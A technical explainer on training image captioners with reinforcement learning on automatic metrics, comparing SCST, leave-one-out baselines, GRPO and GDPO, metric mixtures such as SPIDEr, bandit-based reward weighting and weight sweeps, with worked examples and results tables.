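$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s).$$

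Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy caption and less probable if it scores lower. If the two scores are equal, nothing changes. The method needs only one extra caption per image, and it compares each sample with the caption the model would produce in actual use.

Ranzato and colleagues used a learned baseline, a reward predictor trained alongside the captioner. Rennie and colleagues compared baselines on an attention captioner trained on CIDEr, which reached an average CIDEr of 110.4 without a baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with the greedy one. Most of the gain therefore came from using a baseline of either kind. During the first pass through the data, the greedy baseline gave noisier gradients than the learned one because most samples still scored well below the greedy caption. After that, its gradients were generally less noisy.

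### One update under two metrics

Now suppose that the greedy caption is A, as in the example, and the model samples B. These are the two possible updates:

| Reward | Sample (B) | Greedy caption (A) | Difference | Probability of "brown" after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.800 | 0.819 | −0.019 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.819 | 0.772 | +0.047 | 0.40 → 0.54 |

The last column assumes that training adjusts the raw scores of the two words directly, with an unrealistically large step size of 10 to make the change visible. The same model, image and sampled caption lead to opposite updates. With ROUGE-L, "brown" overtakes "dog", so the greedy caption changes from A to B, which lowers the model's BLEU-1 on the image.

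SCST scales the update for every word in a caption by the same number. The ROUGE-L update therefore also makes "some people" more probable after "near", although neither reference mentions people. Only further samples can correct this, such as one with "near the water" instead.

The metrics agree on some samples. Caption C, "a brown dog runs on the beach", beats A on BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, METEOR and SPICE, so training on any of the five would make C more likely. The effect on the other metrics over a whole training run depends on how often the model samples captions like C and captions like B, which is hard to work out from the formulas.

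### The same captioner trained on four metrics

Rennie and colleagues measured it on COCO by training their simple captioner first with cross-entropy and then on one metric at a time. These are the results on the Karpathy test images, with the best score in each column in bold:

| Trained on | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.6 | 24.1 | 52.3 | 90.9 |
| Cross-entropy, beam search | 29.6 | 25.2 | 52.6 | 94.0 |
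| BLEU | **33.2** | 24.6 | 53.9 | 94.4 |
| METEOR | 25.3 | **25.9** | 51.3 | 80.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 31.6 | 24.5 | **55.4** | 97.7 |
| CIDEr | 31.9 | 25.5 | 54.3 | **106.3** |

All the models used greedy decoding except the one in the second row, which kept three partial sentences at each step.

Each metric is highest for the model trained on it, so none of the four reward-trained models beats another on every metric. But gains from CIDEr training carry over best to the other metrics. Compared with cross-entropy under greedy decoding, CIDEr training raised BLEU-4 by 3.3 points, while training on BLEU itself raised it by 4.6. CIDEr training also achieved 65 percent of the ROUGE-L gain and 78 percent of the METEOR gain that came from training on those metrics directly. BLEU training achieved only 23 percent of the CIDEr gain that came from training on CIDEr, and ROUGE-L training achieved 44 percent.

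Training on METEOR gives the worst results on the other metrics. The METEOR-trained model scored 10.4 points lower on CIDEr, 3.3 lower on BLEU-4 and 1.0 lower on ROUGE-L than the model it started from. Compared with the CIDEr-trained model, it scored 0.4 points higher on METEOR but 25.8 lower on CIDEr. METEOR's heavy weighting of recall probably explains much of this, since it encourages extra guesses that lower BLEU's precision and incur CIDEr-D's length penalty. CIDEr-D counts the same short phrases as BLEU and penalizes both long and short captions, which may be why the other metrics tend to rise with it.

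Training on BLEU or ROUGE-L raises all four scores relative to cross-entropy training with greedy decoding. Compared with cross-entropy training with beam search, however, both lower METEOR, from 25.2 to 24.6 for BLEU training and 24.5 for ROUGE-L training, and BLEU training adds only 0.4 CIDEr. The CIDEr-trained model beats the cross-entropy model with beam search on every metric.

Because of these results, Rennie and colleagues concentrated on CIDEr. They tried training on several metrics together, but this did no better overall than CIDEr alone. They also tried adding models trained on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR to an ensemble, a group of models that write a caption together, but couldn't improve the other metrics substantially without a larger loss of CIDEr. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) also reports the best overall results from CIDEr and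 from SPIDEr, an equal mixture of CIDEr and SPICE, although SPIDEr took longer because SPICE is slow to compute.

The table gives one number per cell, without the spread across random starting points. Its CIDEr row matches the result listed elsewhere in the paper as the best of four runs, so the scores in that row may be slightly high. If the simple captioner varies between runs about as little as the attention captioner did (standard deviations of 0.3 on CIDEr and 0.1 or less on the other metrics), the large differences are reliable. The CIDEr-trained model's lead over the ROUGE-L-trained one on BLEU-4 (31.9 against 31.6) is less certain, as is the 0.1 difference between the BLEU-trained and ROUGE-L-trained models on METEOR.

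The table also has no human ratings. All four metrics compare captions with the same references, so they can rise together without the captions getting better. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017), which studied captions for short videos, the BLEU-trained model had a higher BLEU than the cross-entropy model but did worse with human raters. The CIDEr-trained model improved on all four metrics, and raters preferred its captions for relevance on 21.6 percent of 250 test captions, preferred the cross-entropy captions on 13.6 percent, and saw no difference on the rest. These models kept some cross-entropy in the objective during reward training, so training on the reward alone might turn out differently. Still, nothing in Rennie's table suggests that BLEU training could make captions worse than cross-entropy training does.

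### The record on the COCO server

Rennie and colleagues also submitted captions to the official COCO server. The best CIDEr on the leaderboard in April 2017 was 104.9, and their ensemble of four attention captioners trained on CIDEr reached 114.7. The other scores rose much less: BLEU-4 from 34.3 to 35.2, ROUGE-L from 55.2 to 56.3, and METEOR from 26.6 to 27.0.

This was a large step in 2017, but captioners have long since passed it. It also doesn't isolate the effect of CIDEr training, because the earlier system differed in other ways. Another of their ensembles, which they tested on the Karpathy split before and after CIDEr training, gives a fairer comparison. With beam search, CIDEr rose from 106.5 to 115.2, BLEU-4 from 32.8 to 34.8, ROUGE-L from 55.1 to 56.3 and METEOR from 26.7 to 26.9. METEOR rose by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the simple captioner in the table, partly because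 beam search had already raised the ensemble's METEOR by a full point before any reward training.

### Using the other samples as the baseline

A greedy caption can be unusually good or bad for a particular image, and then it makes a poor baseline. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, instead samples $K$ captions for each image and compares each one with the average of the others:

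$$A_k = r(w_k) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k} r(w_j).$$

The difference $A_k$, usually called the advantage, replaces $r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})$ in the update. Since the model draws the samples independently, the baseline for a caption doesn't depend on that caption, so the earlier proof applies. Luo credits the idea to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. The method is now often called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO.

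Suppose the model samples A, B and C for the dog picture. These are their advantages under three rewards:

| Caption | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "a dog on the beach" | −0.081 | −0.085 | −0.161 |
| B: "a brown dog runs on the beach near some people" | −0.109 | −0.014 | +0.085 |
| C: "a brown dog runs on the beach" | +0.191 | +0.099 | +0.076 |

When the baseline was the greedy caption A, ROUGE-L pushed B up. Now it pushes B slightly down, because C is in the group and scores higher. BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L now agree on the direction for all three captions, so they no longer conflict, at least for this update. METEOR still pushes B up, more than it does C. With more samples, a group is more likely to contain a caption that does well on several metrics, but this doesn't help when the metrics rank different captions highest.

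For his experiments on COCO, Luo gave both methods five samples per image, so that only the baseline differed. On four captioner designs, his variant raised CIDEr by 0.8 to 3.0 points over SCST. The largest gain, from 126.6 to 129.6, came with a Transformer. Of the 28 other scores he reports for these designs, only one fell, a BLEU-4 score that dropped by 0.1. The advantage shrank with a longer training schedule. Averaged over five starting models trained that way, CIDEr was 127.9 for his variant and 127.3 for SCST, and METEOR was the same for both.

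Luo also measured the gradients and found them less noisy than SCST's throughout training. The number of samples matters, however. When he replaced the greedy caption with one other sampled caption, CIDEr fell from 122.7 to 122.1. A single sample is a noisy estimate of the average reward, while the greedy caption's score is more stable, though it may be biased.

### GRPO

Many current captioners use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a close relative of Luo's method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a language model on mathematics problems. *VCap* (2026) applies it to captioning with eight captions per image, and *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a reward based on checklists that a language model writes for each image.

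GRPO samples a group of $G$ captions for an image and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the whole group, including caption $i$. Without the division, this is Luo's method with a different step size, because

$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this equivalence. With five captions, Luo's advantages are 1.25 times as large. Dividing them by their standard deviation within the group gives exactly GRPO's formula, as *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves.

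Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the metric irrelevant, so a CIDEr score of 1.06 can equally be written as 106. But it also changes how much each image counts. If a group has only two captions, with scores of 0.50 and 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, just as they would be for scores of 0.2 and 0.8. A difference too small for people to notice may therefore have as much influence as a large one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes this, and also criticizes the original version for dividing each output's contribution by its length. That division penalizes each word of a long, low-scoring caption less than each word of a short one with the same advantage.

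GRPO also limits how far the model can move. With $\rho_i = p_\theta(w_i)/p_{\text{old}}(w_i)$ for the probability of a caption now relative to its probability when the model sampled it, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

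This version applies to whole captions, while *DeepSeekMath* applies the same idea word by word. The clipping removes the incentive to raise a good caption's probability above $1+\epsilon$ times its old value, or to lower a bad one's below $1-\epsilon$ times its old value, before drawing new samples. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before reward training. SCST has neither the clipping nor this penalty.

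The penalty might also protect the metrics that training doesn't reward, since a model that stays near its starting point has less room to lose on them. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, compared the two methods on a small captioner, with CIDEr as the reward in both cases. On COCO, SCST raised CIDEr from 84.3 to 97.6 but left METEOR and SPICE almost unchanged. On Flickr8k, a dataset of only 8,000 images, it lowered both:

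| Flickr8k | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 34.2 | 14.8 | 41.5 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| SCST on CIDEr | 36.6 | 16.4 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| GRPO on CIDEr | 38.3 | 16.7 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 11.1 |

So training on CIDEr doesn't always raise the other metrics, even those in Rennie's table. The GRPO model dominates the SCST model here, so a higher CIDEr did not require a lower METEOR. Liang also saw validation scores occasionally collapse during SCST runs, while GRPO remained stable.

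It isn't clear which part of GRPO made the difference. Liang's SCST used one sample per image, while his GRPO used five and added the clipping and the penalty. Luo's results suggest that a better baseline accounts for some of the improvement. Separating the effects would require running GRPO without the penalty, and SCST with five samples, on the same small dataset.

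## How are several metrics combined into one reward?

The usual way to train on several metrics is to add them up. The developer picks a weight $\lambda_k$ for each metric $r_k$ and gives a caption $w$ the reward

$$r(w) = \lambda_1 r_1(w) + \lambda_2 r_2(w) + \dots + \lambda_K r_K(w).$$

Each caption still gets a single number, so self-critical training and GRPO work as before. Choosing the weights is the hard part, because the metrics have different scales and vary by different amounts from caption to caption.

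### What the weights do

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the gradient of the combined reward is the weighted sum of the gradients for the single metrics:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \lambda_1 \nabla_\theta J_1 + \dots + \lambda_K \nabla_\theta J_K.$$

The weights set how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another. In the invented table from the first section, captioner A has 36 BLEU-4 and 25 METEOR, B has 34 and 27, and D has 30 and 28. With equal weights, A and B tie at 61. If METEOR counts double, B wins with 88 against 86 for both A and D, and if it counts five times, D wins with 170. Captioner C never wins because B dominates it. As long as all the weights are positive, the captioner with the highest sum is on the Pareto front, because a captioner that dominated it would have an even higher sum. However, a front can also contain captioners that no choice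 of weights selects, as the next section explains.

A metric's influence on the combined reward depends on its units and on how much it varies among the captions that training compares. If CIDEr enters the sum as 106 and METEOR as 0.25, METEOR has almost no influence. BLEU-1 and METEOR both run from 0 to 1, but BLEU-1 scores "a dog on the beach" only 0.019 higher than "a brown dog runs on the beach near some people", while METEOR scores the longer caption 0.163 higher. BLEU-1 would need almost nine times METEOR's weight for the shorter caption to get the higher reward. A metric's average level doesn't matter, because the baseline subtracts it.

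### Rollouts instead of a schedule

Liu and colleagues trained captioners on weighted sums of metrics in 2016, but first they had to find a training method that worked with metrics other than BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues had used MIXER, which trains the first $M$ words of each caption with cross-entropy and the remaining words with the reward, and lowers $M$ step by step until the reward covers the whole caption. Liu and colleagues got poor results when they tried MIXER with CIDEr or SPICE, and found it very sensitive to the schedule, the learning rate and the baseline settings.

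They blamed the way MIXER assigns credit, since it gives every word the reward of the finished caption. Their alternative estimates the value of each word separately with Monte Carlo rollouts. After each word, the model samples several ways to finish the sentence, and the metric scores each completed caption. The average score is the estimated value of that word:

$$Q(w_{1:t}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r\big(w_{1:t},\, \text{completion}_j\big).$$

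A small network predicts the expected value before the word is chosen, and the update for word $t$ is proportional to the difference between $Q$ and this prediction.

Suppose the model has written "a brown dog runs on the beach near" and is equally likely to continue with "some people" or "the water". The finished captions score 0.819 and 1 under ROUGE-L, so the expected value at this point is 0.910. The word "some" gets an update of −0.09 and "the" gets +0.09, whatever the earlier words were. By contrast, self-critical training in the earlier example made "some" more probable along with the rest of the caption.

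Rollouts take fairly little computation because the program doesn't calculate gradients for them. Liu and colleagues report that their training took about twice as long as cross-entropy training. They still started from a model trained with cross-entropy, but they no longer needed to mix the two objectives.

### Seven scores in one reward

Their main mixture was

$$0.5\,\text{BLEU-1} + 0.5\,\text{BLEU-2} + \text{BLEU-3} + \text{BLEU-4} + \text{CIDEr} + 5\,\text{METEOR} + 2\,\text{ROUGE-L}.$$

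Liu and colleagues chose these weights to give all the metrics about the same magnitude, so that the model would not ignore any of them. Multiplying their test scores by the weights shows roughly how well this worked:

| | Before reward training | After training on the mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, all four versions | 1.34 | 1.45 | 0.11 |
| CIDEr | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| METEOR | 1.26 | 1.29 | 0.03 |
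| ROUGE-L | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

The metrics contribute similar amounts to the reward, but BLEU accounts for almost half of the total increase and METEOR for about an eighth. The gains may differ because the metrics vary by different amounts or because some are harder to raise.

These scores are from the official COCO server, multiplied by 100. All the models have the same simple design and use greedy decoding. Adam, in the fifth row, is a widely used optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes.

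| Reward and method | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 94.7 | 25.1 | 53.1 | 72.4 | 29.4 |
| BLEU-4, rollouts | 96.6 | 24.9 | **55.0** | 73.7 | **34.6** |
| CIDEr, rollouts | 99.5 | 24.9 | 54.8 | 73.7 | 33.3 |
| Mixture, MIXER | 92.4 | 24.5 | 53.2 | 72.9 | 30.6 |
| Mixture, MIXER with Adam | 99.1 | **25.8** | 54.5 | 74.7 | 31.7 |
| Mixture, rollouts | **101.3** | 25.7 | **55.0** | **75.4** | 33.2 |
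| CIDEr + SPICE, rollouts | 100.0 | 25.1 | 54.4 | 74.3 | 32.2 |

Training on the mixture with rollouts raised all the scores. The resulting model beat the CIDEr-trained model on every metric, including CIDEr, except BLEU-4, where it scored 0.1 lower. Rennie and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on several metrics did no better overall than training on CIDEr alone. The mixture's 1.8-point lead in CIDEr is well above the variation of about 0.3 that they measured between runs, although they used a different captioner. If the lead is real, the CIDEr-trained model had not reached the highest CIDEr that this design allows, so the difference may have more to do with how well each run went than with a trade-off between metrics.

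The mixture model also beat the best entry on the November 2016 leaderboard, which had a CIDEr of 98.4 and a more elaborate design. The BLEU-4 model had the highest BLEU-4 but a lower METEOR than the cross-entropy model.

Most of the improvement from the original MIXER to rollouts came from changing the optimizer. MIXER's original code used plain gradient descent, and training on the mixture this way lowered CIDEr by 2.3 points. Switching to Adam raised CIDEr by 6.7 points, and replacing MIXER with rollouts added only 2.2 more. But Liu and colleagues needed ten attempts with different settings to get the good MIXER run, whereas repeated runs with rollouts gave similar results.

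### SPICE alone, and SPIDEr

Liu and colleagues did not expect the mixture to give the best captions, because its component metrics correlate only weakly with human judgement. SPICE had correlated much more strongly, so they trained a captioner on SPICE alone, but it wrote long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire truck, the caption begins "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and keeps mentioning buses and streets until it reaches the 30-word limit. For a photograph of people in an office, the caption mentions a man in a chair twice.

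This happens because the formula doesn't penalize repeating a claim, and each added phrase such as "on the street" or "with a man" is another chance to match something in the references. Anderson and colleagues had warned of this kind of gaming.

Liu and colleagues remedied this by adding CIDEr, which discourages both excess length and repetition in the version that COCO uses. They call the sum of the two metrics SPIDEr. They chose equal weights after initial experiments, without a systematic search, and note that a higher weight on SPICE would raise SPICE slightly and lower all the other scores. Equal weights do not mean equal influence here, because SPICE can't exceed 1, while CIDEr can reach 10 and was about 1 for these models. For the fire truck, the model trained on SPIDEr produced "a red fire truck is on a city street", while the model trained on the seven-score mixture produced a caption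 that described it as a bus.

From the SPICE result, Liu and colleagues derived two criteria for a good metric:

1. Captions that people consider good get high scores.
2. Captions that get high scores are ones that people consider good.

A metric can meet the first criterion and fail the second, and they argue that SPICE does. Correlation studies can miss this failure because they score captions written by people and ordinary systems, few of which repeat "with a bus on the street". Training finds the bad captions that score high because it searches for any caption with a high score.

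They also claim that SPIDEr automatically meets the first criterion because SPICE and CIDEr both do. This fits poorly with their own remark that human captions scored lower than the winning systems of 2015 on the standard metrics, which include CIDEr. Only human ratings of the trained model's captions can show whether SPIDEr meets the second criterion.

### The human comparison

For this test, Liu and colleagues randomly chose 492 images from the COCO test set and captioned them with three models, one trained with cross-entropy, one on the seven-score mixture and one on SPIDEr. Three raters with experience in such tasks judged each caption as "bad", "okay", "good" or "excellent", and the majority rating counted. A caption was bad if it missed the main subject or clearly described something that wasn't in the image. Liu and colleagues mainly compared the share of captions that were not bad,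 because they wanted to avoid embarrassing errors.

Raters judged only 38 percent of the cross-entropy model's captions to be not bad. Both reward-trained models did better, and SPIDEr beat the mixture by 4 percentage points, or about 20 images. Pairwise sign tests gave p = 0.003 for the mixture against cross-entropy, p < 0.001 for SPIDEr against cross-entropy, and p = 0.014 for SPIDEr against the mixture. The mixture mainly moved captions from "bad" to "okay" and "good", while SPIDEr also moved some to "excellent". Raters judged 87 percent of 505 human captions to be not bad, far more than for any of the three models.

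People preferred SPIDEr's captions, although the mixture beat SPIDEr on all seven automatic scores. But the study compares only one trained model of each kind, and it doesn't include a model trained on CIDEr alone. SPIDEr adds SPICE to the mixture's metrics and also leaves out BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Either change could explain the advantage, so the study can't show that adding SPICE to CIDEr made the captions better. Liu and colleagues also claim that people preferred SPIDEr's captions to those from training on any other metric, but the study tested only two rewards.

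### Adding first or normalizing first

Liu and colleagues set their weights by hand, but a program can also measure each metric's spread during training and correct for it. The program can do this at two points in GRPO. In standard GRPO with several rewards, it adds up each caption's rewards and then normalizes the sums within the group, as it would a single reward.

A metric that varies more than the others dominates the sum and therefore the advantages. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) simulated two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their formula, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum, which gives 0.20 for the first and 0.98 for the second. They also used GRPO to train language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for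 readability. One model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the example they print, this model rephrased the sentence in English instead of translating it.

They normalize each reward separately and then add the results. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each of the $K$ rewards then has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$. Multiplying CIDEr by 100 no longer changes anything. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, who are not the group behind SPIDEr, use the same step and add another:

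$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \text{batch mean}}{\text{batch standard deviation}},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. The batch contains the groups for many images. Since the advantages in every group already add up to zero, the batch mean is zero, and the second step only rescales all the groups by a common factor. It prevents the updates from growing as developers add more rewards.

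Ye and colleagues apply this method to captions and illustrate it with two samples whose rewards are (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). The table adds a third sample, first with rewards (0.50, 0.50) and then with (0.70, 0.30). The GDPO column leaves out the batch step.

| Group | Rewards | Sum | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.85) | 1.05 | +1.41 | +0.031 |
| | (0.82, 0.18) | 1.00 | −0.71 | +0.032 |
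| | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.063 |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.85) | 1.05 | +1.41 | +0.004 |
| | (0.82, 0.18) | 1.00 | −0.71 | +0.016 |
| | (0.70, 0.30) | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.020 |

The GDPO value for the first sample in group 1 is the sum of its two normalized rewards. The first reward has a mean of 0.507 and a standard deviation of 0.253, which give $(0.20-0.507)/0.253 = -1.211$. The second has a mean of 0.510 and a standard deviation of 0.274, which give $+1.243$. The sum is 0.031.

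### Does adding first lose information?

GRPO gives the third sample the same advantage in both groups, even though its rewards differ. Ye and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the sum of a sample's rewards stays the same and the other samples don't change. They conclude that adding the rewards before computing advantages loses useful detail. Liu, Dong and colleagues similarly argue that GRPO maps different combinations of rewards to the same advantages.

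The proof is correct, but a developer who chooses an equally weighted sum has already decided that (0.50, 0.50) and (0.70, 0.30) are equally good. Giving them the same advantage follows from that choice. GDPO also reduces each caption to one number. Within a group, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are constants, so

$$\sum_k \frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k} = s'_i - \bar{s}', \qquad s'_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i}}{\sigma_k}.$$

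This is a weighted sum with weights of $1/\sigma_k$, minus its average. In group 1, the first reward varies a little less than the second, so it gets 1.08 times the weight, which is enough to change the ranking. The first two samples now both score 1.066 and the third scores 1.040, so GDPO nearly ties two samples that the plain sum separates. With the same weights, GRPO gives +0.70, +0.71 and −1.41, which is the GDPO column multiplied by about 22.

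So GDPO has its own ties, which change from group to group because the weights depend on which captions the model samples. GDPO also does not favor captions that balance the two rewards. It gives the balanced third sample a lower advantage (−0.063) than the lopsided one (−0.020).

Liu, Dong and colleagues support their argument with an example of two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. When one of two samples earns neither reward, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the other earns one or both. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large when the other sample earns both, which seems sensible. But GRPO loses this difference when it divides by the standard deviation, so leaving out that division also restores it.

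Another of their examples doesn't work. Three samples score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no training signal. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but the normalized values are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 for the first reward and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41 for the second, which sum to zero for every sample. This always happens with two equally weighted rewards when the totals are equal, because both rewards then have the same spread. With three or more rewards, GDPO can give a signal where GRPO gives none.

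### When the rewards pull in opposite directions

The larger difference between the GRPO and GDPO columns in the table is in the size of the numbers. In group 1, each reward has a standard deviation of at least 0.25, but the sum has one of only 0.024, because whatever a caption gains on one reward it nearly loses on the other. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trace this to the formula for the variance of a sum:

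$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 + r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

Here the terms are 0.0641, 0.0749 and −0.1384, which add up to a variance of 0.0006. GRPO divides by the square root of the variance, so a difference of 0.05 between two sums becomes 2.1 standard deviations, even if it is only noise in the scores. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) cites this as a reason to use GDPO, which gives a group with so little variance only a small share of the batch's update.

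Hu and colleagues instead want to keep the adjustment, which they see as useful. Their method leaves the sum unchanged, so the developer's weights still apply, and divides by the square root of the sum of the correlations between rewards. In group 1, the correlation is −0.999, and the advantages become +0.75, −0.37 and −0.37. The ranking is the same as GRPO's, but the advantages are about half as large. They compared the three methods on code-writing tasks with seven rewards, using models of four sizes. The average pass rates of GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 points of each other for three of the sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Their own method did best at all four sizes, beating GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

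### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

Liu, Dong and colleagues report larger benefits for GDPO. In one test they trained language models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs of their smaller model, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 percent and 76.3 percent for GRPO. When they removed the division from GRPO, correct formatting fell to 0 percent.

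The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so GDPO probably gives formatting more weight than GRPO does. Rescaling the two rewards by hand might have produced part of the same gain. However, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains text-to-image models, reports that manual weights are very hard to tune when the rewards vary by very different amounts. It also reports that GDPO improved both of its rewards, while training on either one alone made the other worse.

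Dividing by the spread can also give a metric too much weight. GRPO already magnifies tiny differences when there is only one reward, but in a plain sum the other metrics would outweigh them. With GDPO, a metric on which the captions barely differ counts as much as any other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts to use GDPO or a variant, and attributes two of them to minor rewards diluting the main one. The evidence is weak, because these are brief summaries of training logs and one of the runs also ran out of memory.

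Even with normalized rewards, the weights may have less effect than the developer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Staying within the limit was much easier to learn than solving the problems correctly. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers were too long, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Ye and colleagues similarly reward good prose in a caption only if the caption's length is close enough to the reference's.

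### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights assume that each metric matters equally throughout training. Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2020), in *DORB*, instead let a multi-armed bandit decide which metric to train on next. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler at a row of slot machines, and has to divide its choices between options that have paid well and options it has rarely tried. In their system each option is a metric. A round has four steps:

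1. The bandit picks a metric at random, with higher probabilities for metrics that have paid off before.
2. The model trains on that metric alone for a number of steps, using self-critical training.
3. The program measures all the metrics on validation data and rescales each to between 0 and 1, based on the 20th and 80th percentiles of its recent values.
4. The average of the rescaled scores is the payoff, and the bandit updates its probabilities.

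The bandit therefore favors a metric if training on it raises the metrics in general. A second version has a separate bandit for each metric. A controller selects the metric that is furthest behind, and that metric's bandit chooses which reward to train on. ROUGE-L's bandit did not choose ROUGE-L most often, because training on the other two rewards also improved ROUGE-L.

Pasunuru and colleagues tested this on tasks other than captioning, including writing a question about a paragraph, given the answer. The rewards were ROUGE-L, the probability that the question paraphrases the reference, and the probability that a question-answering model can answer it. The single bandit reached a BLEU-4 of 18.68, compared with 18.36 for a model that alternated between the rewards and 18.03 for one trained only on ROUGE-L. People rated the relevance of 200 questions from each model on a five-point scale,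 and the average was 4.56 for the bandit, 4.40 for the alternating model and 4.28 for the ROUGE-L model. The bandit and the alternating model scored almost the same on coherence.

Choosing the reward at random gave nearly the same scores as alternating, with a BLEU-4 of 18.31, so the bandit's learned choices added only about 0.4 BLEU-4 here. Pasunuru and colleagues did not compare the bandit with a fixed weighted sum, because trying 100 values for each of $n$ weights would take $100^n$ training runs. But a developer could try far fewer weightings, as Liu and colleagues did with SPIDEr, and it is unclear whether a bandit beats the best of a few sensibly chosen ones.

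*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) keeps the developer's weights and changes the size of the reward instead. During training, the program stores the validation scores of the best compromises so far and computes their hypervolume, which for two metrics is the area that they cover on a graph. It then amplifies the reward according to

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV}),$$

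where $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is the increase in hypervolume from the new scores. The value is 0.5 if the model has found no new compromise and approaches 2 if it has extended the front a long way.

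## How is the trade-off front found by training many models?

Training on one weighted sum of metrics produces one captioner. With only that captioner, developers can't tell whether other weights would have raised METEOR a lot while lowering CIDEr only slightly. To find out, they can run a weight sweep, in which they train a separate captioner for each of many weightings and compare the scores.

### The steps of a sweep

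With $N$ metrics, a sweep has four steps:

1. Choose $M$ weightings. Each one gives metric $i$ a weight $\mu_i$ of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. For BLEU-4 and METEOR in steps of 0.1, these are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and so on up to (0, 1).
2. Train one captioner on each weighted reward $\sum_i \mu_i r_i$, with the same starting model, data and settings every time.
3. Score every captioner on each metric separately, using validation images, and discard any captioner that another one dominates.
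4. Pick the remaining captioner that best serves the user on the validation images. The test images are only for reporting its final scores. If the developer also used them to pick the winner, part of its lead would be luck.

Rame and colleagues ran such a sweep for BLEU-1 and ROUGE to test a method that needs less compute. For step 4, they assume that the user's own reward becomes known only after training. The user may also choose a model by looking at the list of scores.

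Many developers instead adjust the weights by hand until the result looks acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process", because the developer sees only the few compromises that happen to come up. It also lets engineers choose between objectives when the people affected should make that choice. In an example from the guide, a controller had to make a wet clutch engage quickly and smoothly. The original study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results, but a later study tried several rewards and found better controllers.

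### How the number of models grows

If the weights move in steps of $1/k$, the number of weightings is

$$M = \binom{k+N-1}{N-1}.$$

| Metrics | Steps of 0.25 | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 15 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 35 | 286 | 1,771 |
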